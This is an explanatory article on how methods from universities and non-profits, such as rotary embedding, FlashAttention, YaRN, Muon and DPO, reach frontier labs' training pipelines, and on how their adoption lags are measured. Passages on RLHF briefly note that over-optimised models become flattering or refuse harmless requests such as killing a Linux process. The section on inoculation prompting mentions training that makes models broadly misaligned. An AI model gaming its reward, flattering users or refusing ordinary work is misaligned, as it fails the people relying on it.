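# How methods from universities and non-profits enter frontier AI labs' training pipelines

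## What counts as an outside method entering a lab's pipeline

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. Its training pipeline is the series of steps that turns a large body of text into a finished model. Broadly defined, the pipeline also includes the tests before release and the safeguards after it. Labs invent some of the methods they use, and others come from university groups, non-profits and independent researchers. Tracing these outside methods takes care because "outside" and "entering" are loose terms, and because some of the most important companies publish little about how they train their models.

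### The stages in order

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a chunk of a word) across a huge body of text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on language-model training, Nathan Lambert says that labs usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that they collect and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they use. An outside method can enter here as a filter for choosing which text to keep, an open dataset, or a change to the network's design. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida.

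Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Outsiders have contributed sets of examples, more efficient ways to adjust the weights, and techniques for wording the training prompts.

Preference training and reinforcement learning come next. In these stages, the model produces its own answers and learns from how they are scored. The score may come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks whether an answer is right, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Learning algorithms, scoring models and sets of checkable problems can all come from outside the lab.

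The order is less tidy in practice. According to Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a first batch of reasoning examples, ran reinforcement learning, went back to fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and then ran reinforcement learning again.

Evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, but the results help a lab choose between versions of a model and decide whether to release one, so an outside benchmark can matter a great deal without being part of the training code. After release, monitoring systems check live traffic for misuse. Some use probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) as input.

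### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference training, is based on the idea that people can often judge an answer they could not define with a formula. Several later methods replace one piece of RLHF.

An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example of Lambert's, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains the scattering of short wavelengths, and answer B mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks A. Many such pairs train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

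P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotators' choices.

The language model then learns to score well. It answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, in small steps. The quantity it tries to raise is

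average reward − β × D(current model ‖ starting model)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average, over answers the current model generates, of the natural logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. If an answer is now ten times as probable, that logarithm is about 2.3. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drift.

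The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. If PPO optimizes against it too strongly, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, becoming longer, more flattering, or so cautious that the model refuses to explain how to kill a Linux process.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this recipe standard in 2022, using roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Researchers can try to improve it by replacing a single part. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the PPO step, while RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers.

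### Who counts as outside

A method counts as outside if the people who first published it worked at a university, at a non-profit or independently. Some of the best-known cases fit this definition badly.

LoRA, the most popular way of adapting a model by training a small number of weights, came from a company, so it does not count as a university or non-profit method. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists all eight authors under Microsoft. One also gives a Carnegie Mellon address, but that is weak evidence of an academic origin. University groups also could not have run the experiments, which fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because OpenAI had not released its weights. Another lab that uses LoRA has still adopted an outside method, and it is worth tracing how the method reached that lab, but LoRA's adoption is little evidence of whether a university group could have done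 the same.

Rotary position embedding also came from a company, but a small one far from the frontier. The method encodes word order by rotating each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the model's comparison of two tokens depends on the distance between them. Jianlin Su developed it in blog posts in Chinese. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), all at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, then wrote it up in a preprint, *RoFormer*.

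Researchers at EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that later became a non-profit, read the posts and tested the method. In a 2021 article, *Rotary Embeddings*, they reported a prediction error of 2.759 on held-out text for a small model with rotary embedding, against 2.801 and 2.809 for two established alternatives. They found a similar advantage in a model about ten times larger. They also added the method to four code libraries and explained it in English. Nobody can know whether Western labs would have adopted the method anyway (researchers in China were already interested), but it is fair to say that it originated at a small company and an outside group spread it.

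Inoculation prompting is the most complicated of these cases. It means asking for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model does not learn it as its default. Two teams published it in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) came from University College London, the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They had no lab affiliation, though they ran their main experiments on an OpenAI model through the company's paid fine-tuning service. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did their work in a fellowship that Anthropic runs. Their co-authors included two Anthropic employees and people from the non-profit Redwood Research and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

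According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the teams learned of each other too late to merge, so they coordinated the release and agreed on the name that Tan's group had proposed. The announcement also credits a similar earlier finding that training on insecure code did not make a model broadly misaligned if the prompts asked for such code for educational purposes. "Mixed origin" is the only label that fits, because Anthropic staff contributed to one of the two founding papers. If Anthropic uses the technique, it need not have got the idea from London.

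Mixed cases may well become more common. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, compared language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022 and found that academic and company work grew more alike, while academia's dominance as a source of knowledge weakened. They cite Stanford AI Index figures showing that about 41% of new AI PhDs went into industry and 42% into academia in 2011, compared with 71% and 20% in 2022. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,250 AI papers with public code. Purely academic teams still dominated the literature, but teams with both kinds of author did better in both papers and code. The comparison can't separate the benefit of working with industry colleagues from the benefit of using their computers.

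### Levels of uptake

"Labs use it" can mean very different things, and it helps to keep four levels apart.

1. Cited: a lab's researchers mention the method in a paper. They know of it, and that is about all a citation proves.
2. Tried in research: a lab's researchers run the method in an experiment. With two Anthropic employees among its authors, the paper by Wichers and colleagues puts inoculation prompting at this level and no higher.
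3. Used in one released model: the developer's own statement, report or code shows the method in a model or a running service. Documented adoption begins here.
4. Standard practice: most leading developers use the method as a matter of course. Rotary embedding has got this far. Sebastian Raschka, who catalogues model designs, lists it for Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

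The last step, becoming standard across labs, is easy to overstate. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, for instance, trains separate specialist models, then trains a single student on its own answers with all the specialists as teachers. By 2026, reports on models from Xiaomi, NVIDIA, Moonshot (Kimi K3) and DeepSeek had all described it, yet Lambert calls labs "far from unanimous" about it. Methods can also lose that status. In Lambert's rough chronology, DPO dominated open models in 2024, and RLVR and longer recipes defined the year after.

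### Adoption lag

Adoption lag is the time from a method's first public description to its first documented adoption. The true lag ends when a lab first uses the method, but outsiders can only measure up to the date the lab discloses that use. Since a lab cannot disclose a use before it happens, the measured lag is an upper limit on the true lag. If a lab first trains a model with the method in January and publishes its report in July, the measured lag is six months longer than the true lag.

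The measured lag is an upper limit only if p, the date the method became public, is right, and that date can be hard to establish. Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, explained rotary embedding on 23 March 2021 and referred to an earlier post with a first sketch. The preprint followed in April, and a revised copy is dated August 2022. A later article from EleutherAI cites the method as a 2020 work. If p is set too late, the measured lag can be shorter than the true one, so it no longer provides an upper limit.

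A very short lag may also mean that the second lab didn't get the method from the first. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's January 2026 technical report was the first to document multi-teacher distillation in its current form. The report on GLM-5, from another Chinese developer, described it in February. A month is hardly enough time to read about a method, build it in and train a large model, so the GLM-5 team probably developed it in parallel or drew on the same earlier work. If the lag were counted from Xiaomi's separate paper on the method, which appeared in June, it would be minus four months.

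### Why the record is uneven

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, often publish long technical reports with the training recipe, but closed developers mostly do not. Lambert notes that the most complex models since about 2024 have been released without full training details. The textbook's examples fit this pattern, since its detailed recipes after InstructGPT come from the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit), DeepSeek, Xiaomi, NVIDIA and other publishers of open models, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even for the original ChatGPT, Lambert says in his lecture that OpenAI "hinted" at the InstructGPT recipe.

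Open weights are better evidence of a model's architecture than of how it was trained. Anyone who downloads GPT-OSS can see that it uses rotary embedding, because a network's design has to come with the weights for the model to run. The weights don't come with a similar description of the training data, the learning algorithm or the wording of the prompts. GPT-OSS also doesn't establish which methods OpenAI uses in the closed models it sells.

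A method with no documented adoption may be unused, or it may be in use at a company that has no reason to mention it. The lag between a method's publication and its adoption can be measured only if a developer chose to disclose using it, so average lags describe open-weight developers far better than closed ones.

### The kinds of evidence

Several sorts of evidence bear on how outside methods enter pipelines, and each has its own main weakness.

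| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of citations or of methods named in reports | How widely a method has spread | A citation is not use, and counts miss whatever developers leave out |
| Developers' technical reports | Use in a particular model | Developers choose what to include and seldom test the model without the method |
| Product documentation | That a company offers the method to customers | The company may not train its own main models that way |
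| Controlled experiments | Whether the method helps, other things equal | Most use models far smaller than frontier ones |
| Deployment reports | That a method runs on live traffic | Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements |
| System cards (a developer's report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards) | Safety methods and tests tied to one release | They often leave out the details and origin of a method |
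| Comparisons with ignored methods | What might separate success from neglect | Cases are few, and "ignored" may only mean "undisclosed" |

Comparisons with ignored methods matter most for explaining uptake, but they are also the hardest to do well. An earlier method, SLiC-HF, contained the basic idea of DPO but was never widely adopted. Lambert attributes this to "a combination of factors", without naming them, and says it is always tricky to untangle why researchers adopt one method and not another.

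## Outside methods in published pretraining reports

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) contains the only available count of where pretraining methods come from, though its main question is whether limits on computing power would slow AI research. Barnett, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each one took to develop. The appendix lists each innovation's date, country and sector (academic or industry), which is enough to work out how much of these two well-documented pipelines came from universities.

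### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett started from finished models instead of influential papers. Llama 3 builds on Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, and DeepSeek-V3 builds on DeepSeek-V2, so the catalogue covers methods from all five. A method qualifies if the developers implemented it or cited it as having "inspired" a change of their own. The catalogue is better evidence of adoption than a citation count because most entries have a documented use in a released model. For each method, Barnett added up the computing operations used in the original paper's experiments.

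The appendix lists 24 innovations for Llama and 17 for DeepSeek-V3. Five appear in both lists: the transformer architecture, rotary position embedding, byte-pair encoding, the AdamW optimizer and ZeRO, a Microsoft method for dividing an optimizer's memory among many chips. Barnett coded seven of the 36 distinct innovations (19%) as academic. In the table below, the lag is the time between Barnett's date for the method and the report that documents its use.

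| Academic method | What it does | First public | Documented use | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | Gives groups of threads on a chip separate jobs | Feb 2014 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 131 |
| Byte-pair encoding | Builds a vocabulary of tokens by merging frequent pairs | Aug 2015 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 90 |
| AdamW | Turns error signals into weight changes | Nov 2017 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 63 |
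| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers passing through the network in a stable range | Oct 2019 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 40 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | May 2022 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 9 |
| Context parallelism | Splits one long text among many chips | Oct 2023 | Llama 3, Jul 2024 | 10 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | Shifts to better data as pretraining ends | May 2024 | Llama 3, Jul 2024 | 2 |

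The academic share is 25% for Llama (6 of 24 methods) and 18% for DeepSeek-V3 (3 of 17). The shares are far higher if "outside" means any origin other than the company that adopted the method. Barnett credits DeepSeek with five of its 17 methods, which leaves 12 from elsewhere (71%). Meta developed at least four of Llama's 24: a pipeline for removing duplicate lines, a change to rotary embedding for longer texts, a way of dividing a model among chips, and the Llama 3 scaling laws. That leaves at most 20 from elsewhere (83%).

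Both companies took most of their methods from outside, mainly from other companies. Google and DeepMind account for seven of the 36, including the transformer, as many as all the universities combined.

Barnett's estimates suggest that the computing needed to develop new methods is one reason. Six of the seven academic methods took fewer than 10²¹ operations to develop, and the seventh, annealing, took about 10²³. Four of DeepSeek's five in-house methods took more than 8 × 10²². Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computing, the requirement has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold. If that continues, universities will find it harder to contribute.

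Academics can still contribute for now, though. Barnett found that about half of the methods in the catalogue could have been developed on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, and some academics have access to much more. The experiments on context parallelism ran on the equivalent of about 400 H100s, the second-largest hardware estimate in the catalogue.

### How far to trust the 19%

The catalogue covers only two families of open models, and it depends on what developers choose to cite. Barnett warns that they cite their own organisation's work more readily, so the Chinese share of the catalogue is probably too high and the academic share too low.

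Some of the sector codes are debatable. Barnett coded LLM.int8(), a technique for running models with 8-bit numbers, as industry, but its first author, Tim Dettmers, was at the University of Washington. It also had co-authors at companies. Recoding it as academic would raise the count to eight of 36 (22%).

It is also doubtful that DeepSeek "used" LLM.int8(). *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites it as one of three inspirations for the model's low-precision training. But LLM.int8() reduces the memory needed to run a finished model, whereas DeepSeek trained its model in an 8-bit format, using a scheme it devised itself. The scheme gives each small block of numbers a separate scaling factor, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own block.

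Two of the seven academic entries are also weaker examples of borrowing. Meta described its annealing of Llama 3 as "akin to" the academic work, which came out only about two months before the Llama 3 report. Both the wording and the timing suggest a parallel finding rather than a source. For context parallelism, the academic paper proposed passing blocks of text data around a ring of chips, so that each chip could compute while the next block was on its way. Meta knew of this design but took at most the general idea. In its own design, every chip first gathers all the data it needs, which its engineers found easier to combine with different rules about which tokens may attend to which. Without these two entries, the academic count is five of 36 (14%).

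The catalogue also has gaps. DeepSeek-V3 uses RMSNorm, which Barnett lists only for Llama, and YaRN, a method of mixed origin that Barnett doesn't list. Adding both would bring DeepSeek-V3's academic and mixed entries to five of 19 (26%). The total of 36 also depends on what counts as a separate entry. Multi-token prediction and a training format in which the model fills in missing text each appear twice, once for the original and once for DeepSeek's own version or test of it.

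Universities originated roughly a seventh to a quarter of the documented pretraining methods in these two models. The catalogue doesn't show whether the share is similar at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What the lags measure

The longest lags in the table mostly reflect when the adopter started publishing, so they are a poor measure of how quickly labs pick up methods. Meta published the first LLaMA report in February 2023, so the Llama lag for byte-pair encoding, from 2015, could not have been shorter than seven and a half years. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, nine years after the paper on warp specialization.

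The 40-month figure for RMSNorm has a similar but milder problem. It is an upper limit on how long Meta took to adopt the method in this family of models, and other developers may have been quicker. The lags for FlashAttention and context parallelism are more informative, because both methods appeared shortly before the reports that mention them.

The lag from rotary embedding to LLaMA depends on the starting date. Barnett, who codes the method as industry, uses 3 February 2021, which gives a lag of about 25 months. Jianlin Su's post explaining the method appeared seven weeks later, and counting from that post gives 23 months.

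*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) also provides some evidence on how rotary embedding reached Meta. The paper lists in brackets the inspiration for each change to the network. For rotary embedding it lists GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's family of models, while crediting Su's group with the invention. So EleutherAI's work helped bring the method to at least one Western lab.

### FlashAttention

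FlashAttention, from a group at Stanford, is the clearest case of a lab quickly adopting a university method. It speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each token has query, key and value vectors. The network compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.

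For a text of 131,072 tokens, comparing every token with every other produces a full table of about 17 billion scores for each attention head in each layer, or 34 gigabytes at two bytes per score. A graphics chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its processing units. The standard method spends much of its time moving data, because it writes the table to main memory, reads it back to compute the weights, then writes the weights out and reads them in again.

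FlashAttention never stores the table. It loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, computes the scores for that block, updates a running result and moves on to the next block. The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores, since

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

and the sum is unknown until the last block. The solution is to keep a running sum and correct the average as new blocks come in. Suppose the first block has two tokens whose exponentiated scores are 1 and 3 and whose values are 10 and 20. The running sum is 4 and the average is (1 × 10 + 3 × 20) ÷ 4 = 17.5. The next block has one token with an exponentiated score of 4 and a value of 30. The sum rises to 8, and the new average is (4 × 17.5 + 4 × 30) ÷ 8 = 23.75, exactly what the standard method gives for all three at once. (In practice the method also tracks the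 largest score so far, to stop the exponentials from overflowing.)

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each model weight contributed to the error. This pass uses the attention weights again. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block rather than storing them, because the extra arithmetic takes less time than writing them to memory and reading them back.

Meta's first documented use of FlashAttention came nine months after the method's publication and was only partial. Touvron and colleagues used its backward pass in an implementation inspired by another memory-saving method, which two Google researchers had published in 2021. The implementation was available in xformers, an open-source library.

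A method like this is easy to adopt because it doesn't change what the model computes, apart from rounding. An engineer can run the old and new code on the same input and compare the outputs. As Barnett points out, nobody has to train a large model to find out whether a mathematically equivalent method damages quality. Developing FlashAttention didn't take a large lab either. Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments used hardware equal to about eight NVIDIA A100 chips. RMSNorm does change the computation, so a lab has to train models to see whether it helps. That may partly explain its longer lag, although two methods are too few to establish a pattern.

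### YaRN

YaRN, which is applied after most of a model's training is over, increases the amount of text the model can handle at once. Nous Research, EleutherAI and others developed it, so it came only partly from universities and non-profits.

The problem comes from rotary embedding, which rotates the numbers in a token's vectors in pairs. Some pairs complete a full circle every few tokens, which helps distinguish neighbouring tokens. Others turn so slowly that they may not complete one circle over the longest training text. If a model trained on 4,096 tokens receives 100,000, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model stops working properly.

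An earlier method, Position Interpolation, divides every position by a factor s. With s = 2, a model trained on 4,096 tokens can read 8,192, because position 8,000 gets the angles that position 4,000 had before. But neighbouring tokens also end up half as far apart, which blurs the fine distinctions that the fast pairs encode.

YaRN treats the pairs differently according to their speed. Let r be the number of full turns a pair makes within the original context length, and let α and β be two thresholds. Then

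- if r is above β, the pair keeps its speed;
- if r is below α, the pair slows down by the factor s;
- if r is between them, the pair gets a blend of the two speeds, in proportion to where r falls.

With DeepSeek's settings for V3 (α = 1, β = 32, s = 40) and an original length of 4,096 tokens, a pair that completes a circle every 50 tokens makes about 82 turns, so YaRN leaves it unchanged. YaRN slows a pair that makes only half a turn by a factor of 40. It also rescales the attention scores slightly to compensate for the larger number of tokens that attention is spread over. DeepSeek used a scaling factor of 0.1 × ln(s) + 1, or about 1.37.

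The method still needs a little further training. In *YaRN* (2023), a version of Llama 2 extended this way to 8,192 tokens did about as well after 400 training steps as one extended by Position Interpolation did after 1,000.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a longer extension in two phases of 1,000 steps each, first from 4K to 32K tokens and then to 128K. If every training sequence was full, the two phases used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. DeepSeek had already used the same configuration in V2, published in May 2024, about eight months after YaRN was published in September 2023.

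Meta reached the same context length with Llama 3 without using YaRN. Building on its own earlier research, it slowed the rotations by raising a single constant to 500,000, then trained on about 800 billion tokens while lengthening the context from 8K to 128K. The token count isn't evidence that YaRN is six times as efficient, because Meta may have chosen to train for longer.

Other developers have built YaRN in from an earlier stage. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI pretrained Olmo 3 using YaRN with a factor of 8, which gave the model a native context of up to 64K tokens. The institute applied YaRN only in the eight layers, out of 32, that attend to the full text. The open Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, do not have YaRN built in.

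### OpenAI's gpt-oss card

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their documentation describes some of the company's methods, though OpenAI otherwise says very little about pretraining.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names byte-pair encoding, RMSNorm and FlashAttention, three of the seven academic methods in Barnett's catalogue. The models also use rotary embedding and YaRN, which extends the context of the full-attention layers to 131,072 tokens. The other layers attend to only 128 tokens, so they don't need YaRN.

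The card describes one more outside idea in looser terms. In ordinary attention the weights always sum to 1, so each head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. OpenAI added a learned number to the denominator used to calculate the weights, so they can sum to less than 1 and the head can ignore the text. The card calls this "similar to" two earlier proposals, off-by-one attention and attention sinks. Off-by-one attention came from a blog post by Evan Miller, a software developer. Like Meta's "akin to", the phrase leaves open whether OpenAI's engineers took the idea from earlier work or noticed the resemblance afterwards.

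Most of this would have been visible in the released models even if OpenAI had not reported it. The exception is the use of FlashAttention, because the same weights would work with any exact method of computing attention.

The measured lags for OpenAI are therefore very loose upper limits. FlashAttention's lag is 38 months at OpenAI and nine at Meta, and YaRN's is 23 months at OpenAI and eight at DeepSeek. OpenAI released no open-weight language model in the meantime, so it had little occasion to disclose either method, and the longer lags don't show that its engineers were slow.

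The card has less information about OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI states that the open models' tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, so byte-pair encoding is documented in models that the company sells. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filter for dangerous content in the pretraining data and trained the open models to reason with techniques similar to those for o3, but it doesn't attribute the filter or the techniques to outsiders. It is unknown whether GPT-4o or o3 uses YaRN.

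The short section on pretraining gives the chip type, the software, the computing time (2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model) and a broad description of the data. It doesn't name the optimizer, the algorithm that determines how the weights change at each step. This omission is unfortunate because the most striking recent example of an outside method being adopted in large-scale pretraining is an optimizer.

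### Muon

For years the usual optimizer was AdamW, an academic method used to train LLaMA, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Muon, which Keller Jordan and six collaborators released in 2024, is the first serious alternative to be used on very large models. They developed it on small models. Muon's page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, lists a record for training an image classifier (2.6 seconds on one A100 chip, down from 3.3) and a 1.35-fold improvement on the speed record for training a small GPT-2.

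Most of the weights in a transformer are in matrices. At each training step, the gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and optimizers usually smooth it over recent steps to get a matrix called the momentum, M. The momentum tends to be lopsided. A few directions dominate, and the rest hardly change the network even if they matter for learning. Muon evens them out. Any matrix can be written as

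M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each one, its singular value. Muon replaces M with U Vᵀ, which keeps the directions but sets every strength to 1. This step is called orthogonalization.

Computing U and V exactly would take too long at every step, so Muon approximates the result. It first scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1 and then applies the same formula five times. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do very quickly, and changes each strength x to

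3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

If three of the strengths start at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, after five rounds they are about 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70. None has reached 1, but the 90-fold difference between the largest and smallest has almost disappeared.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was the first lab to document Muon at scale. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., February 2025) reported that the original version of Muon lost its advantage as models and training runs grew. The second author, Jianlin Su, invented rotary embedding before he moved to Moonshot.

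The team found that some weights kept growing during long runs until they became too large for the 16-bit format to represent precisely. It fixed this with weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

The size of Muon's updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry in an update is 1 ÷ √max(A, B). That is about 0.011 for a matrix of 2,048 by 8,192, and eight times as large for one of 128 by 128. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 whatever the shape. The full rule became

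new W = W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

where W is the weight matrix, O the orthogonalized momentum, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. AdamW's updates usually have typical entries between 0.2 and 0.4, so a lab switching to Muon can keep the learning rate and weight decay that it had already tuned. That removes a good deal of the cost of trying it.

Liu and colleagues used this version to train Moonlight, a released model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They estimated from smaller experiments that Muon needs about 52% as much computing as AdamW for the same result. The lag is at most 14 months, counting from the start of 2024.

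It was unclear whether Muon would work on much larger models. AdamW treats each weight separately, so thousands of chips can each update their own share, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. In Moonshot's first implementation, each chip collected the full matrix, orthogonalized it and kept only its own part, so many chips repeated the same work. *Dion* (April 2025), which proposed an alternative, estimated that Muon would take about 24 seconds per step on the largest matrices of a model like Llama 3 405B. That model trained for roughly a million steps, so the optimizer alone would have added about nine months.

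Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error. The estimate in *Dion* doesn't apply directly to K2 because it is a mixture of experts, a network of many smaller parts, only some of which process any given token. The matrices in such a network can be much smaller than those in a conventional model of the same size.

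Under Muon, attention scores can grow until training becomes unstable, so for K2 Moonshot added QK-Clip, which scales down the query and key weights when the scores get too high. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip.

Later work removed much of the duplicated computation. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report from another developer, describes assigning each matrix to a single chip, which orthogonalizes it for all the other chips. The engineers used Muon as the main optimizer throughout training, along with Moonshot's QK-Clip, and kept AdamW for the token embeddings, the output layer and parameters that aren't matrices. *DMuon* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes software that brings the time per training step to within 2% of AdamW's on average.

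By mid-2026, researchers were treating Muon as a normal part of frontier pretraining. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses Muon with a weight decay of 0.1 in a small-scale setup meant to reproduce frontier conditions. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) cites recent technical reports as evidence of Muon's growing use, but finds that it tends to make fast progress early in training and slow down later. Such papers suggest that Muon has spread well beyond Moonshot, but they don't establish that most leading labs use it, and there is no comparable documentation for closed labs.

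Public software has also adopted the modifications. PyTorch, the open-source framework OpenAI used to train gpt-oss, now includes Muon with two options for the size of its updates. The default follows Jordan's original code, and the other follows Moonshot's formula, which lets users keep their AdamW settings.

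## Direct preference optimization: entry into and exit from leading recipes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, using one formula that fits into ordinary fine-tuning code. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method in May 2023. Its six authors all worked at Stanford, and one also belonged to CZ Biohub, a non-profit research institute. By July 2024 Mistral, NVIDIA and Meta had used DPO in released models. Two years later it had nearly disappeared from leading developers' published recipes.

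### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the quantity that RLHF maximizes, the average reward minus the drift penalty β × D. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the current model gives answer y, π₀(y) the starting model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) the reward. Written out, the quantity is the average, over the current model's answers, of

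r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

PPO works towards the maximum in small steps, but researchers already had a formula for the best possible model:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

The formula raises the starting model's probabilities for answers with a high reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two answers, each with a starting probability of 50%, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the first probability by e (about 2.72) and the second by 1. Dividing both results by Z shows that the best model gives the first answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, the penalty for drift is stronger, so the best model gives that answer only 52.5% of the time.

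To see why no model can do better, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β ln Z

If this expression replaces r(y) in the quantity that RLHF maximizes, π₀ cancels and what remains is

β ln Z − β × D(current model ‖ best model)

Z does not depend on the current model. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π*.

The formula was of little practical use as it stood, because nobody can compute Z, which sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers.

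The Stanford group found a way around this. RLHF's formula for human choices, σ(r(A) − r(B)), depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z, and it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π(A) ÷ π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B) ÷ π₀(B)))

There is no longer any need for a separate reward model. The language model supplies an implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. Training adjusts π until the formula fits the annotators' choices, and the loss for each pair is

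loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

This example uses β = 0.1, the default in the Stanford experiments. Before training, the current model is identical to the starting model, so both logarithms are zero, P is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 (making it 7.4 times as probable) and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 1, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. P is then σ(0.3), about 57.4%, and the loss is 0.554.

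Each pair changes the model's weights in proportion to the probability that the formula still assigns to the wrong choice, 42.6% in this example, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this scaling the model's output could degenerate.

One weakness of DPO is that a model can lower its loss while becoming less likely to give the answer people preferred. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 4, the margin would again be 0.3 and the loss would be the same. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes a training run on a small OLMo model in which the margin widened while the probability of the chosen answers could still drift down. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones that no annotator has judged.

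DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas PPO keeps generating new ones and scoring them. Working from a fixed set takes much less compute. It also lets a lab calculate the starting model's probabilities once, in advance, which halves peak memory use, according to Lambert in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. But the model gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during training.

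### Finding data and settings that worked

The Stanford group could develop DPO cheaply because others had released much of the data and many of the models it needed. It used 170,000 dialogues with preference labels from Anthropic, summary comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected, and open models from EleutherAI. DPO matched or beat PPO in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the group left much larger models to future work.

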